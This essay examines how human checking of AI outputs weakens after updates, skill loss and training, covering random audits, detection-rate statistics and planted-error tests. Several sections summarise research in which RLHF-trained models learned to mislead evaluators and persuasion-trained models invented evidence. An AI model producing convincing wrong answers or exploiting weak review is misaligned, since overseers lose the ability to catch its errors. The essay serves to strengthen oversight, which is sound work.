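Someone who has used a tool for a year often knows where it goes wrong and can focus her checks on those places. An update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose a fifth of an agent's work involves databases, and most of its errors have been in that fifth. The programmer who uses it checks only the database work and catches 80% of the errors there. An update then fixes most of the database errors but introduces new ones in work she doesn't check.

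| Per 1,000 outputs | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs among the 200 she checks | 40 | 6 |
| Errors she catches | 32 | 5 |
| Errors she misses | 18 | 25 |

The agent now makes 40% fewer errors, but more of them get past her. She finds 5 errors where she used to find 32, so the agent seems to have improved far more than it has, and she may decide to check even less.

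In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) produced this effect in a game. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead pay for a perfect answer, but then they earned nothing for that round. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so players could profit only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

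Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players did better if the remaining errors were all of a kind they already knew. If the update introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not changed. Under the game's payoffs, a player who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts 80 right answers in 100 rounds and earns $3.20. If all of the new Marvin's errors fall outside the area she avoids, and she doesn't adjust, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents.

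The players' scores recovered as they learned the new pattern, but they found out after every round whether they had been right. People at work may wait weeks for such feedback, or never get it. The players also had only 75 rounds of experience with the old Marvin. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that updates most disrupt users who already know a system well and feel confident about when to trust it. In the laboratory, one early failure made students check more, but an update has that effect only if users notice the new errors or hear about them. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

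Real language models do make new errors after updates. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of older and newer models and counted the questions that the older model answered correctly but the newer one got wrong.

| Type of question | Share of the older model's correct answers that the newer model got wrong, across the five pairs |
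|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 25% to 29% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3% to 24% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 5% to 55% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10% to 25% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 10% to 14% |

The newer model was more accurate overall in 24 of these 25 comparisons. In the best case, an update to the Chinese model Qwen, the newer version got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 school mathematics questions that the older version had answered correctly. But the newer version made so few errors that those 31 were more than a third of them.

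These were small models that anyone can download, and each answered every question only once. Some of the older models' correct multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, and a newer model would often get those questions wrong by chance. The percentages for the large models behind commercial coding agents could be much lower. *MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study of such reversals, found more of them when an update improved the model less overall. Users may therefore have more to relearn after updates that seem less important.

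### Drivers without satellite navigation

A user who notices that a tool has become less reliable can go back to checking everything, but she may have become worse at checking. Satellite navigation is a good place to look for this loss of skill, because many people have used it for years and researchers can test how well they find their way without it.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) estimated how many hours 50 young drivers in Montreal had ever spent using GPS. The drivers then explored virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. Those who had used GPS more noticed fewer landmarks, drew less complete maps of the maze and relied less on the landmarks' positions to find their way.

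The relationships were weak. Most of the significant correlations with lifetime use were around −0.2, so use accounted for about 4% of the differences between drivers. Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of use with 11 measures of navigation, and 9 of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. They also tested only for harm, which makes a harmful effect easier to find.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. They had not planned a follow-up when recruiting, and many drivers had moved away or could not be reached. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, including map drawing. On the second of two trials of one maze test, the correlation with hours of use was −0.68, but it could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. The correlation was 0.05 on the first trial and −0.15 for the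 two trials combined, which was not significant.

People with a poor sense of direction may use satellite navigation more, which would produce the same correlations. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because the heavier users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But in one maze those ratings were unrelated to every measure of performance, and in the other, people who rated themselves higher did slightly worse on the test trials. The heavier users could therefore have been worse navigators from the start without knowing it.

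A later meta-analysis by Laura Miola and colleagues combined 23 studies, most of which tested people only once. Hedrih (2024) reports in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* that people who used satellite navigation more knew slightly less about their surroundings and reported a slightly poorer sense of direction. The meta-analysis found no significant link with wayfinding, the ability to get from one place to another. Miola and colleagues think the influence runs both ways, with weaker navigators using the technology more and then getting less practice.

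None of this measures whether drivers check the directions they receive. The result on knowledge of the surroundings is probably the most relevant, as a driver who knows the area can tell when a turn leads the wrong way. But people who lack that knowledge haven't necessarily lost a skill, because a driver who has followed spoken directions since moving to a city may never have learned its layout.

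### Endoscopists after routine AI use

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors then used it for about half their patients, depending on the examination date.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as doctors becoming worse at detecting cancer, but the study counted adenomas, most of which never become cancerous. The 22.4% is a share of all the patients examined, not of those who had adenomas,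 because nobody knows how many had adenomas that the doctors missed.

The study compared different patients at different times, and every centre adopted AI, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall in detection. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, in the three months after AI arrived, up from 795 in the three months before, and doctors in a hurry may find less. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. This suggests that a heavier workload or a change in the patients lowered detection rates both with and without AI, unless the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

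These were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a marker to appear on the screen. They might be able to break that habit of attention more quickly than they could relearn a skill.

### Spotting false news after a month with AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. Then they judged new items without help. Each item was a headline with a picture, and AI had generated the fake ones.

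Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average when they discussed the items with the chatbot. On the new items at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Participants had already used the chatbot by the end of the first session, so this is not a comparison with their accuracy before the study, as MIT News describes it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

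People therefore seem to have done worse just after using the chatbot and then at least partly recovered before the next session. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependence or tiredness as possible causes. Participants had discussed only 12 items with the chatbot in a month, which seems too few to weaken a skill. They may also have become bored, and the last two sessions ended with six items to judge instead of four.

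Accuracy fell on fake items but hardly changed on real ones, so participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least for the rest of the session. If they had only become more inclined to call everything real, they should have got more of the real items right.

The researchers acknowledge that their study had no group working without AI. Such a group would show whether accuracy falls anyway because people tire of the task or later items are harder. The study used only 49 items. The researchers had also removed beforehand the six that their chatbot got wrong, so participants had good reason to trust it and little chance to practise catching its mistakes.

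Rani and colleagues also sorted participants by how their written comments changed. They put 27% in a group that came to believe the AI was teaching them, and called this false confidence because accuracy was falling. But accuracy fell on average across all 67 participants, and those who felt they were learning may have been right. The categories are also loose, since the paper quotes one participant's admission of being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

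### Why checking again may not be enough

A reviewer can start checking more of a tool's work within a day, but if she has lost skill, her ability to spot errors may take much longer to recover. Suppose her tool produces 100 wrong outputs a year, and her employer discovers that she has been checking only a fifth of its work and tells her to check everything again. She will then review all 100 wrong outputs, but if her skill has declined, she may miss some that she would once have caught.

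| | Checking rate | Detection rate | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the tool was new | 100% | 80% | 80 |
| After years of light checking | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| After the order to check everything | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The order makes her catch five times as many errors, but she still misses 50, compared with 20 when the tool was new.

Lost skill also makes each check less worthwhile. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, an uncaught error wastes an hour, and the tool is wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves an average of 2.4 minutes per check. One who catches 50% saves only 1.5 minutes, which is less than the check takes. If she cared only about her time, she would be right to stop checking, but then she would get even less practice.

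How far this applies depends on how much skill a check requires. An accountant who compares a total with a bank statement needs little, and she could do it as well after ten years with the software as on her first day. A programmer looking for a security hole has to recognise the fault herself, because she has nothing to compare the code with. The call workers in Allegheny County were somewhere in between, because the correct information was in the records but they had to know what to look for. They had learned that before the tool arrived.

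## What weaker checking does to human spot checks of AI

An employer who orders a reviewer to check everything again replaces the checks she chose to make with assigned ones. AI developers do this on a smaller scale when they assign people a random sample of a model's outputs to review. Most of the studies so far looked at people who chose what to check, so only some of the findings apply to these audits.

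### Assigned and discretionary checks

A rule can keep the checking rate constant. If software picks one output in twenty and a reviewer has to record a verdict on each one picked, she checks 5% of outputs however much she trusts the model. She can't turn off the checks the way many users of coding agents turn off permission prompts.

Random selection also avoids two problems that arise when reviewers choose what to check. A reviewer who looks only at suspicious outputs will overestimate the error rate, and one who looks only where the tool used to fail will miss errors that appear elsewhere after an update. US financial auditors follow the same principle under *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard, which states that every item should have a chance of being selected. A user who is good at guessing which outputs are wrong may find more errors per hour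 than a random audit would, but her results won't show how common errors are.

A rule can't set how thoroughly people check or what share of errors they catch. The PCAOB separates sampling risk, the chance that a sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which includes the chance that an auditor misses a misstatement in a document they have examined. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk, so an auditor could examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement.

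The findings most likely to carry over to audits are those about what happens after someone opens an item. More than half of the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. An auditor reading her four-hundredth similar transcript could miss errors for the same reasons, or because she has lost the skill to recognise them. Under a quota, reviewers who would otherwise check fewer items may instead check each one less thoroughly. A reviewer with eight hours for 100 outputs has almost five minutes for each, but if her employer raises the quota to 400, she has 72 seconds.

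Auditors have one advantage over ordinary users because they know they are looking for errors. If they also have a clear list of faults to look for, as the students in the app-store experiment did, they should catch more than Anthropic's coding testers, who had no instructions to look for dangerous commands.

Checking a random sample also can't reveal anything about items that were never in the pool. The PCAOB warns that sampling a company's recorded debts won't uncover the unrecorded ones. Likewise, reviewing a sample of a security monitor's alerts won't uncover the attacks it missed.

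### The chance of catching a rare failure

Let s be the share of outputs in the sample and d the detection rate. A reviewer catches a particular bad output only if it enters the sample and she recognises it, which happens with probability s × d. It escapes with probability 1 − s × d. If there are k bad outputs and each escapes independently of the others, they all escape with probability (1 − s × d)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

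1 − (1 − s × d)^k

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs in a month and a reviewer examines a random 5% of them, or 500.

| Detection rate | Chance of catching at least one of 10 bad outputs | Chance of catching at least one of 100 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 99% |
| 80% | 34% | 98% |
| 17% | 8% | 57% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 22% |

The two lowest detection rates are the early and late blocking rates from Anthropic's dangerous-command test, used here as illustrations. Auditing AI outputs is a different task, and people doing it could have a much higher detection rate.

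Even a perfect reviewer would probably miss a fault that affects one output in a thousand, because the sample probably contains no examples of it. A fault that affects one output in a hundred is much easier to find, and the reviewer's detection rate then makes a large difference.

The chance depends only on the product of s and d, so a larger sample can make up for poor detection. A reviewer who recognises 17% of bad outputs would have to examine about 2,350 outputs to match the 34% chance that a reviewer who recognises 80% gets from 500. A reviewer who recognises 5% would have to examine all 10,000 to match the 40% chance that a perfect reviewer gets from 500.

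Repeating the audit helps too. If the agent makes 10 bad outputs every month, the chance of catching at least one within a year is 99% at a detection rate of 80%, 64% at 17% and 26% at 5%. Spot checks are therefore better at finding faults that cause damage gradually than faults that cause it all at once.

### What a clean audit rules out

Often a reviewer finds no errors. If a share e of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error will find none in n reviews with probability (1 − e)^n. For small error rates this is close to exp(−e × n), which falls to 5% when e × n is about 3. After n reviews with no errors found, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

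An imperfect reviewer finds errors at a rate of e × d, so 3/n is the limit for e × d. The limit for the error rate itself is

3 / (n × d)

After 500 reviews that find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.6% if the reviewer recognises every error, 3.5% if she recognises 17% of them, and 12% if she recognises 5%. In 10,000 outputs, that means up to 60, about 350 and 1,200 bad outputs. These limits are the highest error rates consistent with the audit, not estimates of the actual rate. At a detection rate of 17%, 500 reviews provide as much evidence as 85 perfect ones, and the reviewer would need about 2,900 error-free reviews to bring the limit back down to 0.6%.

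The same correction applies when an auditor does find errors. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor can tolerate $50,000 of misstatements in a $1 million account. She estimates $10,000 from her sample, so she can be reasonably confident that the account is sound. But if she recognised only 17% of the misstatements by value, the corrected estimate would be about $59,000, above the limit.

To make this correction, an organisation has to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. A run of clean reviews could result from a very good model or from tired reviewers.

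### When a good record stops applying

Both formulas assume that the outputs people rely on come from the same mix as the ones in the sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 500 outputs, the developer updates the model, and she checks 50 more, all without finding an error. If the new version could fail in new ways, her record for it is 50 reviews, not 550, and the limit is about 6% even with perfect detection. The older reviews are still some evidence if the two versions are similar, but she would need a reason to think they are. The same problem arises when people start giving an unchanged model harder work. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its safety report on a new model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), acknowledging that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

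A change in incentives can be harder to notice than a new version or new work. The rate at which reviewers find errors is the error rate times the detection rate (e × d), so it falls if the model makes fewer errors or if its errors become more convincing. If 4% of a model's outputs are wrong and reviewers recognise 80% of the errors, they will find errors in 3.2% of the outputs they review. If a new training method leaves the error rate at 4% but cuts the detection rate to 20%, they will find errors in 0.8%, and the model will seem to make a quarter as many errors as before.

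Spot checks are impractical for ruling out rare but severe errors. To show with 95% confidence that such an error occurs less than once in 100,000 outputs, a perfect reviewer would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding one. A reviewer who catches 17% of these errors would have to check nearly 1.8 million without finding one. Under PCAOB standards, auditors examine an item individually instead of sampling it if they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as when the item is large enough to distort the accounts by itself. A company could likewise have someone review every irreversible action an agent proposes and sample the rest, though its reviewers would still miss some of the dangerous actions.

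In most fields, people eventually discover the errors that reviewers miss, because a later experiment fails or a product breaks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this safeguard is missing when people assess whether a very capable AI system is safe to deploy. If their assessment is too optimistic, the first clear sign of the mistake could be a disaster.

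### Wrong answers that convince reviewers

Training can make errors harder to recognise even if nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training then pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound good, the model can score well by producing more of them.

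*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models of the time. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. RLHF training hardly improved the outputs' accuracy, but evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones.

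| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs not accepted before training | Wrong outputs not accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

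These percentages are close to detection rates, although they include cases in which the evaluator was only unsure. The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and its incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples could be misled in the same way.

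Later work casts doubt on how far ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were not given the story. The model being trained was given so little of the story that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the text it had, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the three set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

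The criticism weakens the claim that standard training misleads people, but the evaluators did become worse at judging these particular models, even though they made no less effort. Developers may face a problem similar to the experiment's flaw when the work is difficult. Raters who lack the time or knowledge to judge whether an answer is right can reward only how convincing it seems, much like a reward model that has never seen the story.

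The evidence is stronger for models that developers deliberately train or instruct to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models, in which the training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The most persuasive prompt instructed models to supply facts and evidence. With it, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. If each claim takes a minute to check, checking a whole conversation would take over 25 minutes instead of under 10. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), two models whose task was to steer people towards wrong answers did so more effectively than paid human persuaders.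 Neither study measured whether people detect errors when they look for them.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The models were trained only to increase a juror's belief in the defendant's guilt, and the juror was another model. Against a juror that was hard to convince, the prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. But its later inventions were easier for a model to recognise as false by comparing them with the court record. Pressure to persuade therefore doesn't always make errors subtler, and an auditor who had the record might have caught more of these. The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics.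 The penalty depends on someone or something recognising the dishonesty.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a simpler way detection rates can fall. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. In an invented example, reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, and training removes nine-tenths of the easy errors.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
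|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 80 | 8 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors reviewers would catch | 76 | 11 |
| Errors reviewers would miss | 24 | 17 |
| Detection rate | 76% | 40% |

The model has improved, and fewer errors get past the reviewers. But their detection rate has almost halved, although they are as good as ever. Anyone judging the model by the number of errors found would think it had improved nearly sevenfold, when its errors have fallen less than fourfold.

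### Experts who disagree

Some outputs are hard to judge even for attentive specialists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to build a test of whether AI models can judge research. They recruited ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. If every pair of proposals had a right answer, and researchers were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, 53% agreement would mean that each was right about 62% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher had both discussed and felt strongly confident about.

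For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, or 83% for the 50 pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model they tested in August 2026 matched the choices 60% of the time. A random audit can't leave out hard cases in this way.

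Nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, so these disagreements can't be counted as missed errors. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and more time might have brought their judgments closer together. But more care would settle only some of the disagreements. In 17% of them, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere, and in 21% they disagreed about how to weigh qualities such as importance and novelty. An audit of this kind of work could produce a precise pass rate that depended largely on which researcher reviewed which proposal.

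### How missed errors enter training and tests

When people's verdicts become training labels, a missed error affects more than one output. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of the errors and never reject a correct output. They will label 10 outputs as wrong and 990 as right. Their labels are 96% accurate overall, but a model trained on them will be trained on four-fifths of the errors as if they were correct.

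These labels can also make a bad automated grader look better than a good one. A grader that approves everything agrees with the reviewers on 990 outputs, or 99%. A perfect grader, which flags all 50 errors, agrees with the reviewers on only 960, or 96%. A developer who chose the grader that agreed more often with the reviewers would choose the one that catches no errors.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that people can overlook even a change to their own verdict. Fifty online workers chose the better of two AI answers, as people do when producing training data. On some trials, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. The workers failed to notice 91% of these swaps. They had to rely on memory, because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side, and the experiment did not test whether they could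 find errors in the answers. Still, the result suggests that asking reviewers to justify their verdicts is a weak safeguard against careless verdicts.

Reward models can tolerate some random mistakes in their labels. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels, the reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy is a poor warning sign, though, because the gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of labels where the choice was closest nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. People probably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so real mistakes may do more harm than the same number of random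 ones.

When half of a reward model's training labels were reversed, the answers it picked from sets of up to 64 were no better than answers chosen at random. The scores it gave its picks still rose as the sets grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

Errors can stay in shared data for months before anyone notices them. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI answers with ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by reading examples themselves, which shows that spot checks can work, but they found it months after the data's release. Bowkis and colleagues expect similar problems if AI agents begin to design the metrics that other research tries to improve, since a flaw in a metric would affect every project that used it.

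### Combining weak checks

Oversight can still work when each reviewer's detection rate is low, because an organisation can combine many weak checks. If m reviewers examine the same wrong output and each independently recognises it with probability d, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − d)^m. With a detection rate of 17%, nine reviewers would together catch about 81% of errors. Human and automated checks can be combined in the same way. If a reviewer catches 17% of errors, automatic tests 50% and a monitoring model 60%, the three together catch about 83%.

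These calculations assume that the checks miss errors independently, meaning that when one check misses an error, the others are no more likely to miss it. Reviewers who never speak to one another can still tend to miss the same errors if they all lack the same knowledge. The table compares three cases in which each reviewer catches 17% of errors. In the middle case, no reviewer can catch half of the errors, and each catches 34% of the other half.

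| Number of reviewers | Misses are independent | Half of errors are invisible to everyone | All reviewers miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 61% | 44% | 17% |
| 10 | 84% | 49% | 17% |

The same problem affects the earlier calculation of the chance of catching one of ten bad outputs. If all ten contain the same kind of error, a reviewer who doesn't recognise it in the first will probably miss it in the others.

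There is some evidence that people tend to miss the same errors. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training, depending on the task, so the trained model's outputs misled most of them. The programmers mostly wrote a few simple tests, and a second programmer who did the same would have added little. AI checkers can miss the same errors too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes. They give the example of ten papers that look convincing together because each suggests a new model is safe, but that could all be wrong at once if they rest on the same unproven assumption about how such models work.

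Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of ten reviewers wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs, about 18% of correct outputs will be flagged by at least one reviewer. In a batch of 10,000 with 10 bad outputs, someone would have to look into more than 1,800 flagged outputs to find the 8 or so that were actually bad. After a few weeks, she might start dismissing the flags the way doctors dismiss allergy alerts.

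Checks that use different evidence are more likely to miss different errors. Two people who read an agent's report of its work may both believe the same false sentence, but someone who compares the report with the computer's logs could still notice that the work never happened. To measure how often two checks miss the same errors, an organisation needs a set of known errors, which it can get by planting some deliberately.

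## Ways to keep human checks effective

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some itself. Airports have long done this with X-ray images of luggage, and have collected far more data on it than anyone has for AI.

### Planted threats in airport luggage

Many airports use a system called threat image projection. While a screener checks passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. If she reports it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was artificial, and she examines the bag again without it. If she lets it pass, the system records a miss. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags.

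In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. The scores therefore help to compare screeners but overstate how many real threats they would catch.

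Planting threats may also improve detection, because it makes targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for two rare targets, a T and an O. In one experiment with 81 students, adding planted targets raised the detection rate for genuine ones from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. The method added 50 screens to every 150, a third more work.

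When the researchers planted only one of the two target letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain this result. A company that plants only invented citations might therefore make its reviewers better at finding those, but not at finding faulty calculations.

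Planted targets can also make people readier to report a problem without making them better at recognising one. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether one reader could do better than two if the time saved went to reading images with planted tumours. Volunteers searched artificial images, 4% of which contained a real target; planting raised the share with any target to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, single readers with planted targets found more of the real targets than pairs did, but they also raised more false alarms and were about equally good at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the other experiment, single readers with planted targets took an average of 22.8 seconds to clear an image, compared with 13.5 seconds for readers in pairs. Each experiment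 had only 14 first readers, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed, but Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

Other ways to help people spot rare targets have worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also increased false alarms.

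### Planting errors among AI outputs

A company could use the same method to measure how well its reviewers check AI. It would take real outputs, plant known errors in some, mix them all into the reviewers' normal work and record the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. After each verdict, the software would reveal any planted error and remove it, so that it never reached a customer or training data.

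Suppose a reviewer examines 500 real outputs and 50 planted errors in a month. She catches 20 of the planted errors, a detection rate of 40%, and finds 6 errors among the real outputs. Dividing 6 by 0.4 gives an estimate of 15 real errors, or 3% of the real outputs, compared with 1.2% from the uncorrected count. With only 50 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 26% and 54%, which would mean between 11 and 23 real errors. This range doesn't account for chance in which outputs she happened to see.

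Measuring one person accurately takes many planted errors. At the airport, about 100 projections per screener were enough at first for 70% of the differences between scores to reflect real differences between screeners. By the end of the four years, reaching 70% took 189 projections, because nearly everyone was scoring well and screeners differed little. Buser and colleagues advise a stricter standard if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took 159 projections at first and 324 by the end. A company that can plant only 50 errors per reviewer should therefore use them to measure the team rather than to rank its members.

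If planted errors make reviewers more alert, a company that plants them only during an annual audit will measure a higher detection rate than its reviewers achieve during the rest of the year.

### Reviewers who recognise the planted errors

Planted errors are not a useful test if reviewers can spot them because they look artificial. Some airport screeners say they have caught fake threats projected into X-ray images this way, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. To test how much this matters, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger showed 83 professional screeners 600 images from an airport (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). About one image in six contained a badly aligned threat, and those threats were easier to detect. But the researchers estimate that without the misalignment, the airport's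 miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Easy hiding places distorted the results more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out sparsely packed bags and trays, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. An AI's mistakes may likewise be hardest to see in long, complicated outputs, so a company that plants errors mostly in short, simple outputs will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real mistakes.

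Reviewers can also memorize the planted errors. The airport Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every item, and replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. A screener with the average workload would have seen each item more than once a year. Detection of projected threats rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity.

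Planted errors in AI outputs are probably easier to disguise than a fake bomb in a scan of a tray, because text has no angles or shadows to get wrong. But if one model writes all of them, reviewers may learn to recognize its style. A company could test for this by asking reviewers to tell planted errors from real ones that were discovered later. If reviewers do better than chance, the planted errors need to be more realistic. Real errors from past incidents make good material, but they include only the kinds of mistake that somebody eventually noticed.

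### Training with failures

Planting errors during training takes less effort than planting them throughout years of use. In the Berlin experiments on decision aids, a single early failure made students check more for the rest of the session. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had already tested planted failures in a simulated control task with 24 participants. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more completely, though still not fully. Manzey and colleagues report that when the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, 21% of all participants (five people) followed it. That number is too small to establish whether the training prevented errors as well as increasing checking.

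*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, found a limit to the benefits of experiencing failures in training. The researchers trained some of another 24 participants with an alarm that sometimes failed to go off, and only told the others that failures might happen. Participants who had experienced the missed alarms later relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults when it stayed silent. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and were just as likely to follow a wrong one, as 75% of participants did across both groups.

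Training with failures therefore seems to have the same weakness as planted targets, because people learn to guard against the failures they have met. A programmer whose training included an agent deleting the wrong files might watch for deletions but still accept a false claim that all the tests had passed. Training should cover every important kind of failure and add examples when an update introduces new kinds.

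Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts are as subject to it as beginners. The Berlin results don't contradict this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since participants with the best training still skipped some checks. None of these experiments followed people for more than a few sessions, so nobody knows whether a bad experience in the first week still makes someone careful in the sixth month. The theory of learned carelessness predicts that the effect would wear off by then.

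### Judging before seeing the advice

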